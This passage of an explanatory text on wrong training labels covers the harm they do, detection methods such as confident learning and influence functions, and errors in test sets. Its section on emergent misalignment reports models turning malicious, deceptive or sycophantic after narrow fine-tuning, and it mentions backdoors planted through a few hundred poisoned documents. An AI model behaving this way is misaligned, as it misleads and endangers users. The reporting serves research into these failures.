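| | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
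| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, phrase overlap (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

On the reviews, the harm to Qwen2 grew much faster than the share of wrong labels. If the model had learned the task and then given wrong labels as often as they appeared in its training set, it would have scored about 77% with 20% of labels flipped and 59% with 40% flipped. Its actual scores were 90.7% and 57.7%, so the correct labels mostly outweighed the wrong ones at 20% but not at 40%.

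Typing errors did little harm, probably because a misspelled review still has the right label. Wrong translations did little harm to the two larger models, possibly because each French sentence taken from another example trains the model towards a different wrong answer. Flipped labels on positive reviews all train it towards the same wrong answer.

The results are uneven, probably in part because of chance. Llama-2 answered questions worse with 30% of the answers corrupted than with 40%. When the researchers repeated its 40% run on the reviews with three other random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the examples, it scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. How they chose the flips also mattered. For GPT-2, the 75.5% in the table matches the result for flips selected for their influence, while the same number of random flips gave 82.3%, so the table may overstate the harm from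 random errors.

Real annotators differ widely in reliability. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe a data set in which 4,048 crowd workers marked personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. The workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%, and ordinary fine-tuning gives them all the same weight. REALM instead learns a reliability β for each worker while it trains the model. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p and there are K classes, the loss is

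$$-\ln\left(\beta p + \frac{1-\beta}{K}\right)$$

With two classes and a p of 1%, the label has about 15% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy if β is 0.9, and about 2% if β is 0.5. On three data sets with workers of mixed quality, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers chose the most and least reliable workers for these data sets, which favours a method that learns to tell them apart. In their simulations, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew with model size, but their largest model had only 780 million parameters.

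Llama-2, the largest model in the table, has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Newer experiments include models of up to 671 billion parameters, but they mostly use answers that are all wrong in a similar way, so they don't show whether random errors harm larger models less. They do show that the harm from wrong answers can spread far beyond the task the model was trained on.

### Emergent misalignment

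In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security holes, and the answers didn't warn about them. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

The rate of bad answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

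Two control data sets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on either set showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder for a person checking the data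 to spot. Other models are susceptible too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

A test of the trained task would miss this wider damage. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on 5,400 insecure coding examples and held out another 600. The held-out answers are also insecure, so a model does well on them by writing insecure code. To look for damage outside coding, the researchers had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Across the training runs, the correlation between progress on the coding task and scores on these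 completions averaged only 0.07.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. A developer who watched only that loss would have thought the model was improving.

### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but in the coding sets it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure code. These thresholds apply to the standard questions, and other questions can reveal damage when a much smaller share of the examples is wrong.

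Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat answers in the training data. They then asked the model the standard questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
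|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained with the Python format even when only 5% of the examples were insecure. Diluting the insecure examples with good ones hides the problem partly because a model can reach a low training loss on the whole mixture by behaving well on chat prompts and badly on prompts that look like the insecure examples. The good examples therefore needn't correct what the model learned from the bad ones.

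Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

Repairing a model may also leave some misalignment behind. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. After Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good chat examples, plain questions produced almost no misaligned answers, but the Python format still produced them 0.41% of the time. The further training clearly helped and little misalignment remained, but testing with the plain questions alone would have suggested a complete repair.

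A small share of bad data can also matter in the first stage of training. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting a few hundred documents in the training data gave models a hidden fault. The number of documents needed changed little as the models and their training data grew.

### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues explain the effect with personas, which are characters that a model learns from its original training text, such as villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Such a persona makes wrong answers about cars more probable, so strengthening it lowers the loss on many bad examples at once. It also strengthens the persona's other behaviour, which then appears in answers on unrelated subjects.

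To test this, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, before and after fine-tuning, and looked for patterns that had become stronger. The pattern with the greatest effect on misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

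*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the relevant patterns exist before fine-tuning. Removing a small set of them from the activations throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

A model could also fit the bad examples with a narrow rule, such as giving bad advice only about cars. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches the general solution more easily. Similarly, a feature common to a hundred pictures changes faster than a feature of only one. The finding would also explain why, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased the misalignment, since examples from more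 varied subjects have less in common apart from being bad.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning on unusual data wears away a model's earlier safety training, whether or not the answers are wrong. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd answers. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used answers that people had written on a chemistry forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more.

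Erosion can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version, and that fine-tuning on correct advice caused none. The evidence fits the view that odd data does some harm by itself and wrong answers add to it.

### How common and how large the effect is

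Much of the uncertainty comes from measurement. Another language model usually grades the answers, and researchers count those below a chosen score as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues regraded the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers may therefore come from the grading.

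Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code doesn't make every model misaligned. Only two of the twelve open models they tested became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They attribute the effect to overtraining, since in five of the seven affected runs the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. Training on reckless medical advice affected all twelve models, and none could learn 90% of that task without becoming misaligned. Some of this difference comes from the test, because its questions about harm and safety are much closer to medical advice than to code.

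Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen data sets. If a model shows a behaviour in a share r of its answers before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, their measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who found larger effects in larger models, because none of these eight models had more than 70 billion parameters. The extreme values should be read with some caution, because Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from a loss of competence, and the fine-tuning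 method adjusted only part of Qwen3.8's network.

An overall rate can also hide a change in one behaviour. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Deception increased in every model. In Gemma-4-31B its Δ was 0.425, compared with an average of 0.079 over all behaviours. A Δ of 0.425 would raise the share of deceptive answers from 60% before fine-tuning to 77% after it.

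### Disagreement in preference data

Annotators who compare two answers often disagree about which is better. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

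Agreement gives a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each annotator misses it independently with probability η. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2$$

Agreement of 72.6% between annotators corresponds to an error rate η of about 16%, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of the recorded preferences. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched 72.4% of the preferences of annotators who had contributed to their training data and 69.6% of those of other annotators. The estimate of η treats all disagreement as error, but some of it comes from differences in taste. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't match the preferences of two annotators who consistently want different things.

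Random errors in the recorded choices shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. Suppose people who make no mistakes would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If 16% of the recorded choices are flipped at random, the share preferring A falls to 77% and the score difference to 1.2. A still has the higher score, but at this error rate the reward model needs about twice as many comparisons to learn that one answer is slightly better than another.

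Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that raising the share of wrong preferences in the training data by 10 percentage points could lower a language model's win rate by 30 percentage points. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's answers were preferred.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove an error that annotators share. An annotator who can't check a claim may choose the answer that sounds more convincing or agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters the user's mistaken view over a correct one. A reward model that has learned this preference gives flattering answers higher scores, and a language model trained to raise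 its score produces more of them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o because the model agreed with users excessively.

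## Finding and removing bad training examples

Reading every training example to find errors is rarely practical, since one person who spends 30 seconds on each of 100,000 examples needs more than 800 hours. Most methods therefore give each example a suspicion score, and people read only the highest-scoring ones. The score usually comes from a model trained on the same faulty data, so it is much less useful if the model has already learned the errors.

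### Ranking by loss

The simplest score for finding bad examples is the loss. The developer trains a model, computes its loss on each training example and inspects the examples from the highest loss down. Wrong labels should come near the top, because the loss is largest when the model assigns high probability to a different label from the recorded one.

Ranking examples by loss finds wrong labels only while the model's predictions still contradict them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly the loss becomes less reliable. The researchers took ViT-S, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 pictures labelled by crowd workers. Three workers labelled each picture, and this version of the data uses a wrong label wherever any of them gave one, so about 40% of the labels are wrong. The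 chance that a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one (the AUC) was 0.980 after two passes through the data and 0.757 after forty. Guessing would give 0.5.

By then the network predicted 99% of the wrong labels. A wrong label predicted with 99% probability has a loss of 0.01, the same as a correct label predicted with that probability. Comparing predictions with labels was even less useful, because they still disagreed on only 0.6% of the examples. The mistyped input (50, 5) was hard to detect for a similar reason. It pulled the regression line so close that it had the smallest residual of the five points.

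A developer who saved a copy of the model early in training can rank examples by their loss under that copy. Another option is to follow each example throughout training, as the "area under the margin" does. This measure is the model's score for the recorded class minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. Pellegrino and colleagues used it as one of their two detection methods. A mislabelled example tends to have a low average, because similar examples push the model towards a different label. To set a cut-off, the method assigns a few examples to an invented extra class, so their labels are certain to be wrong. It then flags every example whose average is below the 99th percentile of the averages for this group.

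### Confident learning

The method in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) relies on the fact that a model can't have fitted a label it wasn't trained on. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

1. Split the training set into four parts. For each part, train a model on the other three and record the probability it gives to every class.
2. For each class j, compute a threshold, the average probability of j among the examples labelled j:

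$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i = j} \hat{p}_j(x_i)$$

3. Count an example as a likely member of class j if its probability of j reaches t_j. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Enter the counts in a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each likely true class, and scale each row to the number of examples with that label.
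5. Use the table to decide how many examples to flag, and a ranking to decide which.

The thresholds correct for a model being more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. If the model gives a picture labelled "fox" a probability of 0.85 for dog, the picture counts as a likely dog. If the model gives it 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for fox, it counts as neither, although a simple comparison of label and prediction would flag it as mislabelled.

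Scaling the counts can also change how many pictures are flagged. Suppose 1,000 pictures are labeled "fox", and 600 of them count as foxes, 60 as dogs and 340 as neither. Scaling the 660 counted pictures up to 1,000 gives an estimate of 1,000 × 60/660, or about 91, dogs. The developer can flag the 60 pictures counted as dogs, which is the default, or the 91 for which the probability of dog exceeds that of fox by the most.

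Northcutt and colleagues prove that the default method finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones under three conditions. Labeling errors must depend only on the true class, a picture of a fox must be more likely to be labeled "fox" than a picture of anything else, and the predicted probabilities must fall on the right side of the thresholds. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, the default method found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

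The results for ImageNet were less precise. The researchers checked a random sample of 500 flagged pictures by hand and found some problem with 58% of them. That figure includes pictures with several objects or overlapping classes, so the share of plain label errors was lower. The table of counts also exposed faults in the list of classes. It counted 645 pictures labelled "projectile" as missiles, and it showed that the swimsuit class "maillot" occurs twice, which relabelling single pictures can't fix.

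Confident learning also repeats the mistakes of the models it relies on. With a simple text classifier, it flagged sarcastic one-star Amazon reviews as probable five-star reviews. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the label errors that confident learning reported and those that people recognised.

Systematic errors violate the first condition. Suppose annotators labelled nine in ten genuine invoices as spam. All four models would learn to classify invoices as spam, so their predictions would match the wrong labels. If the method flagged any of these invoices, it would flag the ones that were labelled correctly.

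### Influence functions for trained models

An error matters most if it changes predictions for other cases. The direct way to find out is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but a data set of 100,000 examples would need 100,000 trainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted Hampel's influence function to estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test case z′, deleting z changes the loss on z′ by approximately

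$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on training example z changes with the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ estimates how the example shifts the trained parameters, and ∇L(z′) converts that shift into a change in the loss on test example z′. If z′ is z itself, the result is the example's self-influence, which serves a similar purpose to Cook's distance in regression.

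For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries and is too large to invert. Koh and Liang compute the product of H⁻¹ and ∇L(z′) without building H, using either an iterative solver or random samples of the data, and reuse the result for every training example. The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Networks seldom satisfy this assumption, so Koh and Liang add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H to keep the calculation stable.

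On a small network with 2,616 parameters, the influence estimates for the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. In a test on spam, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of 4,147 emails and simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence, which is an email's estimated effect on the model's loss on that same email. The simulated checker found the flipped labels faster this way than by checking the emails in order of loss.

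A training example can be highly influential and still be correct. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, so the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Their records were correct, but the model made the error because the other children's records had been removed.

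*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found influence estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and sensitive to settings such as weight decay. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) described the cause as still unclear and examined the metrics and procedures used to test the estimates.

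Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the tests should not have compared the estimates with the results of retraining. Retraining from new random weights can produce a quite different network, whether or not the deleted example mattered. If the original training stopped early, retraining for longer also changes the model for reasons unrelated to the example. The influence formula instead describes a small adjustment to the existing model that removes the example's effect while keeping other predictions nearly unchanged. For most networks, the estimates' error relative to that adjustment was at least ten times smaller than the other discrepancies.

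This defence is good enough for finding suspicious examples, which requires a useful ranking but not an exact forecast of what retraining would do. It doesn't help with wrong labels that the model has already fitted. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks along with the loss, so a wrong label to which the model gives a probability of 99% has hardly any self-influence. In Li and colleagues' experiment on the crowd workers' labels, a simpler self-influence score that leaves out H had an AUC of 0.747 after forty passes, no better than the loss.

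### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues propose a way around this problem in a preliminary version of their paper, dated November 2026. They noticed that when a model fits a wrong label, the example's gradient shrinks but keeps much of its pattern. In each layer, the gradient combines the layer's response to the picture with an error signal that depends on the label. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" therefore produces a gradient that combines the response to a cat with the error signal for a dog, a mixture typical of neither class.

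To isolate the pattern, the audit takes the absolute value of each entry of the gradient and divides by their sum:

$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

The gradients (3, −1, 0) and (0.003, −0.001, 0) both become (0.75, 0.25, 0), so a fitted example is as easy to compare as an unfitted one. The audit uses the gradients of selected layers in the last four blocks of the network and averages the patterns of all examples with the same recorded label. It then measures how well an example fits a label y by

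$$m_i(y) = \cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_y\big) - \max_{c \neq y}\cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_c\big)$$

where μ_c is the average pattern of class c and the cosine measures similarity. Finally, the audit finds the other class whose average is most similar, recomputes the gradient as if the example had that label, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the recorded one. The cat labelled "dog" should fit better as a cat. The procedure needs only the trained model and its labelled training examples, and it also proposes a corrected label.

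The table shows results for ViT-S after it had fitted nearly all of its training labels, averaged over five runs on 5,000 training examples each. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were wrong. Confident learning had an advantage because it trained the model four additional times.

| Training labels | Share wrong | AUC, loss | AUC, label-swap | AUC, confident learning | Precision, label-swap | Precision, confident learning |
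|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one random annotator | 5.2% | 0.830 | 0.900 | 0.981 | 89% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 8.3% | 0.880 | 0.958 | 0.989 | 93% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong answer where available | 39.4% | 0.757 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 97% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 58.4% | 0.757 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 99.6% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, crowd workers | 41.3% | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 96% | 84% |
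| Food pictures labelled by web search | 19.2% | 0.816 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 74% | 46% |

The audit recovered much of the signal that was no longer in the loss, and its flags were more precise than those of confident learning. But it can miss most errors when they are rare. With one random annotator per picture, it flagged only 24% of the wrong labels, while the figures for confident learning imply that it flagged about two thirds. The audit was also much weaker on text. Its average AUC across nine settings with three language models was 0.723, though the other scores computed from the final model reached only 0.53 to 0.58.

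The audit's main advantage is speed. It checked 5,000 pictures with ViT-S in 14 seconds, while the extra training runs for confident learning took about 23 minutes. It suits a developer who takes over a finished model and has no record of its training. A developer with an early copy of the model needs the audit less, because the plain loss after two passes had a higher AUC on the crowd workers' labels (0.980) than the audit of the final model (0.965).

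### Most flags can be false

Wrong labels are usually a small minority, so even a good detector can flag more correct examples than mislabeled ones. Suppose 3% of 100,000 examples are mislabeled, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 2,400 of the 3,000 mislabeled examples and 4,850 of the 97,000 correct ones, so about a third of the 7,250 flagged examples are mislabeled.

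With 20% of the labels wrong, the same detector would flag 16,000 mislabeled examples and 4,000 correctly labeled ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. Many published tests use noise rates of 20% or more, so the precision they report doesn't apply to cleaner data.

A false-flag rate of 5% is realistic for some data sets and too high for others. Li and colleagues ran confident learning on the original labels of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which they treated as correct. It flagged 4.6% of the examples in CIFAR-100 and 0.3% in CIFAR-10. At a rate of 0.3%, the detector in the example would flag 291 correct examples, and 89% of its flags would be right.

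The false flags do harm because they fall mostly on unusual examples. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct examples overall could flag more than half of the correct pictures of albino animals. Losing 5% of the correct examples would hardly affect training if the losses were spread evenly across the data.

### Wrong examples and rare ones look alike

Neither a wrong label nor a correct label on a rare case can be predicted from the rest of the data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman informally defines a learning algorithm as memorising a label if the model predicts that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to do so without it. He argues that an accurate model may have to memorise such labels, because real data have a long tail of rare kinds of case, many of which occur only once or twice in the training set.

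Suppose 1,000 rare kinds of case together make up a tenth of all cases, with each kind accounting for one case in 10,000. A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 368 of these kinds exactly once, and those kinds will make up 3.7% of future cases. A model that memorises the single example of each kind can get those cases right, but a model that ignores the examples as probable noise will get them wrong unless something else in the data indicates the right label.

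If 3% of the labels are also wrong at random, the same training set contains 300 wrong labels. A score based on how well the other examples predict a label will rank the 300 wrong labels and the 368 rare cases together near the top. Deleting both groups would remove all the wrong labels but raise the error rate on future cases by up to 3.7 percentage points.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes limits to the argument, since memorising can harm a model when the noise rate is high and it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

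According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, self-influence is high for both bad examples and useful rare ones, so it can't separate them. A useful rare example can be distinguished because it helps the model predict at least one test case correctly. A developer can check this only with correctly labelled test cases of the same rare kind, which are as scarce as the training examples.

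Wrong labels are also more common on difficult pictures, which increases the overlap. In the CIFAR-10 data with one random annotator, 62% of the wrong labels were on pictures that at least a tenth of all annotators got wrong, compared with 10% of the correct labels. The label-swap audit found at most 18% of the wrong labels on these difficult pictures and 39% of those on the others.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that cleaning training data can make a model worse. Its benchmark tests models that learn to pick out rare cases such as fraud. The researchers relabelled some normal training examples as anomalies, then compared results with and without cleaning by Cleanlab, a program that implements confident learning. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of a model's alarms are correct as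 it catches more of the anomalies. Cleaning raised this area by 9.6 percentage points for SOEL-NTL and 8.2 for TabM, two models that were very sensitive to the mislabelled examples. It lowered the area by 3.2 points for TabPFN, 1.7 for DevNet and 1.6 for CatBoost.

Averaged over this noise and the opposite kind, where anomalies are labeled "normal", five of the twelve models improved and seven got worse, two of them negligibly. Yao and colleagues think cleaning removed difficult but valuable examples that the robust models could have used. The pattern fits this explanation, but they didn't check which examples the program removed.

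The same overlap causes trouble for methods that give difficult cases more weight. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is meant to protect neglected groups by minimising the average loss on the worst-predicted part of the data instead of on all of it. In one version, training uses only the 10% of examples with the highest loss. If 3% of the labels are wrong and the model confidently predicts a different label for each of those examples, their high loss puts them all in that 10%, and they make up 30% of the examples used for training.

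Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) performed poorly and erratically on real data, and identified its sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. Their remedy drops a small share of the examples with the highest loss, then applies DRO to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability in their experiments. It relies on errors having the highest losses and neglected cases the next highest, but a correct example from a very rare group may have the highest loss of all.

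### Deleting, relabelling and down-weighting

The table compares the main options for handling the 7,250 flagged examples from the calculation above. It assumes that down-weighted examples count a fifth as much as others and that the proposed label is right for 73% of the wrong examples, the median that Li and colleagues report for their audit.

| Treatment of the flagged examples | Effect on the 4,850 correct ones | Share of wrong labels afterwards |
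|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.0% |
| Deletion | Lost | 0.6% |
| Automatic relabelling | Given a wrong label | 6.1% |
| Down-weighting to one fifth | Four fifths of their weight lost | 1.1% by weight |
| Review by a person who makes no mistakes | None | 0.6% |

Automatic relabelling doubles the error rate here, because it corrects 1,752 labels but makes 4,850 correct ones wrong. When the proposed labels are this accurate, relabelling reduces the number of errors only if more than 58% of the flagged examples are wrong. The label-swap audit exceeded that percentage in all the image experiments in the earlier table, but confident learning fell below it on the food pictures.

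Deleting flagged examples can't create new errors, and it has the strongest experimental support. When Northcutt and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, deleting the flagged examples raised a network's accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%. An older method that reweights the loss reached 60.5%. With 70% of the labels wrong, deletion raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 32.4%. Deletion can also shrink some classes more than others, so Northcutt and colleagues give the remaining examples of those classes more weight.

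Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing which training examples to delete. Before deletion, ViT-S had an average accuracy of 77.3% over eleven noisy data sets. The average rose to 85.8% after they deleted the examples with the highest loss, 90.2% after they deleted those flagged by the label-swap audit, and 90.3% with confident learning. Deleting the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than two points, so the gain came from the choice of examples. On data without added errors, deleting the examples flagged by the audit changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

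These results are less reassuring about rare cases. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, and average accuracy hardly changes if a model gets worse on a kind of picture that makes up one in a thousand. The anomaly-detection benchmark is a better guide to that risk because the rare cases are the ones that matter there.

Down-weighting a flagged example is a compromise between keeping and removing it, since a rare example flagged by mistake keeps some influence. The loss functions that Pellegrino and colleagues tested down-weight examples during training, without a separate list of flags. Down-weighting protects less against wrong labels when the model is flexible, because a network that trains until it fits every label will eventually fit the down-weighted ones too. It therefore works best with early stopping.

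Human review is the only option in the table that removes errors without also removing correct examples. At 30 seconds each, checking 7,250 examples takes about 60 hours, compared with more than 800 for the whole data set. A developer can save more time by automatically deleting the common examples among the 7,250 and sending only the unusual ones to an expert, because losing a few ordinary invoices or pictures of cats does little harm. The expert needs better information than the original annotators had, because a reviewer who follows the same faulty instruction about invoices will confirm every wrong label it produced.

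## When the test set repeats the errors of the training set

A model that has learned errors from its training set can still score well if the test set contains the same errors. Developers usually make the test set by splitting their labelled data at random, which puts the same kinds of error in both parts.

Suppose a company's annotators labelled 50,000 emails and were told to mark every message with an invoice attached as spam, so they mislabelled 2,500 genuine invoices. If the company sets aside a random fifth of the emails for testing, the test set will contain about 500 of those invoices, and between 460 and 540 in 19 out of 20 such splits. Cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with different parts of the data held out, doesn't expose the errors, because every part contains its share of mislabelled invoices.

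### Random errors in the test labels

Test labels that are wrong at random do much less damage than labels that repeat the training set's errors. If a share r of two-class labels is wrong at random, a model with a true error of e has a measured error of r + (1 − 2r)e, so the ranking of models stays the same for any r below one half. A developer who knows r can also calculate the true error. With 5% of the labels wrong, a measured error of 6.8% means a true error of (6.8% − 5%)/0.9 = 2%.

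The main effect is that test results become less precise. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a gap of 1 percentage point between two models shrinks to 0.9 points. For a model with a true error of 2%, the standard error of the result on 10,000 test cases grows from 0.14 points to 0.25. More test cases make up for both.

### Systematic errors in the test labels

The formula fails when the model's mistakes coincide with the wrong labels. Suppose the company's test set has 10,000 emails, and the only wrong labels are on 500 genuine invoices marked as spam. Filter A has learned the annotators' rule and sends every invoice to the spam folder. Filter B classifies the genuine invoices correctly but makes somewhat more mistakes on other emails.

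| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the 500 genuine invoices | spam | not spam |
| Mistakes on the other 9,500 emails | 190 (2%) | 285 (3%) |
| Measured accuracy | 98.1% | 92.15% |
| True accuracy | 93.1% | 97.15% |

Filter A scores almost 6 points higher than filter B on the recorded labels, but in use it would be about 4 points worse and would lose every genuine invoice. Because 5% of the test labels are wrong, a filter that never made a mistake would score only 95% on this test. A developer who chose by test score would therefore prefer A to a perfect filter.

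A short formula covers both kinds of error. Let r be the share of test labels that are wrong, and let a be the share of those wrong labels that the model reproduces. With two classes,

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = r\,(2a - 1)$$

A model's measured accuracy is too high if the model reproduces more than half of the wrong test labels, and too low if it reproduces fewer than half. When the errors are random, the share it reproduces, a, is its ordinary error rate, so every reasonable model loses nearly the same amount of measured accuracy. In the table, a is 1 for filter A and 0 for filter B, so A's measured accuracy is 5 points too high and B's is 5 points too low.

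A larger test set only makes the wrong figure more precise. With 10,000 emails, the 95% confidence interval for A's accuracy runs from about 97.8% to 98.4%, far above the true 93.1%. Reading through the 190 predictions counted as wrong doesn't help either, because none of the 500 invoices is among them.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

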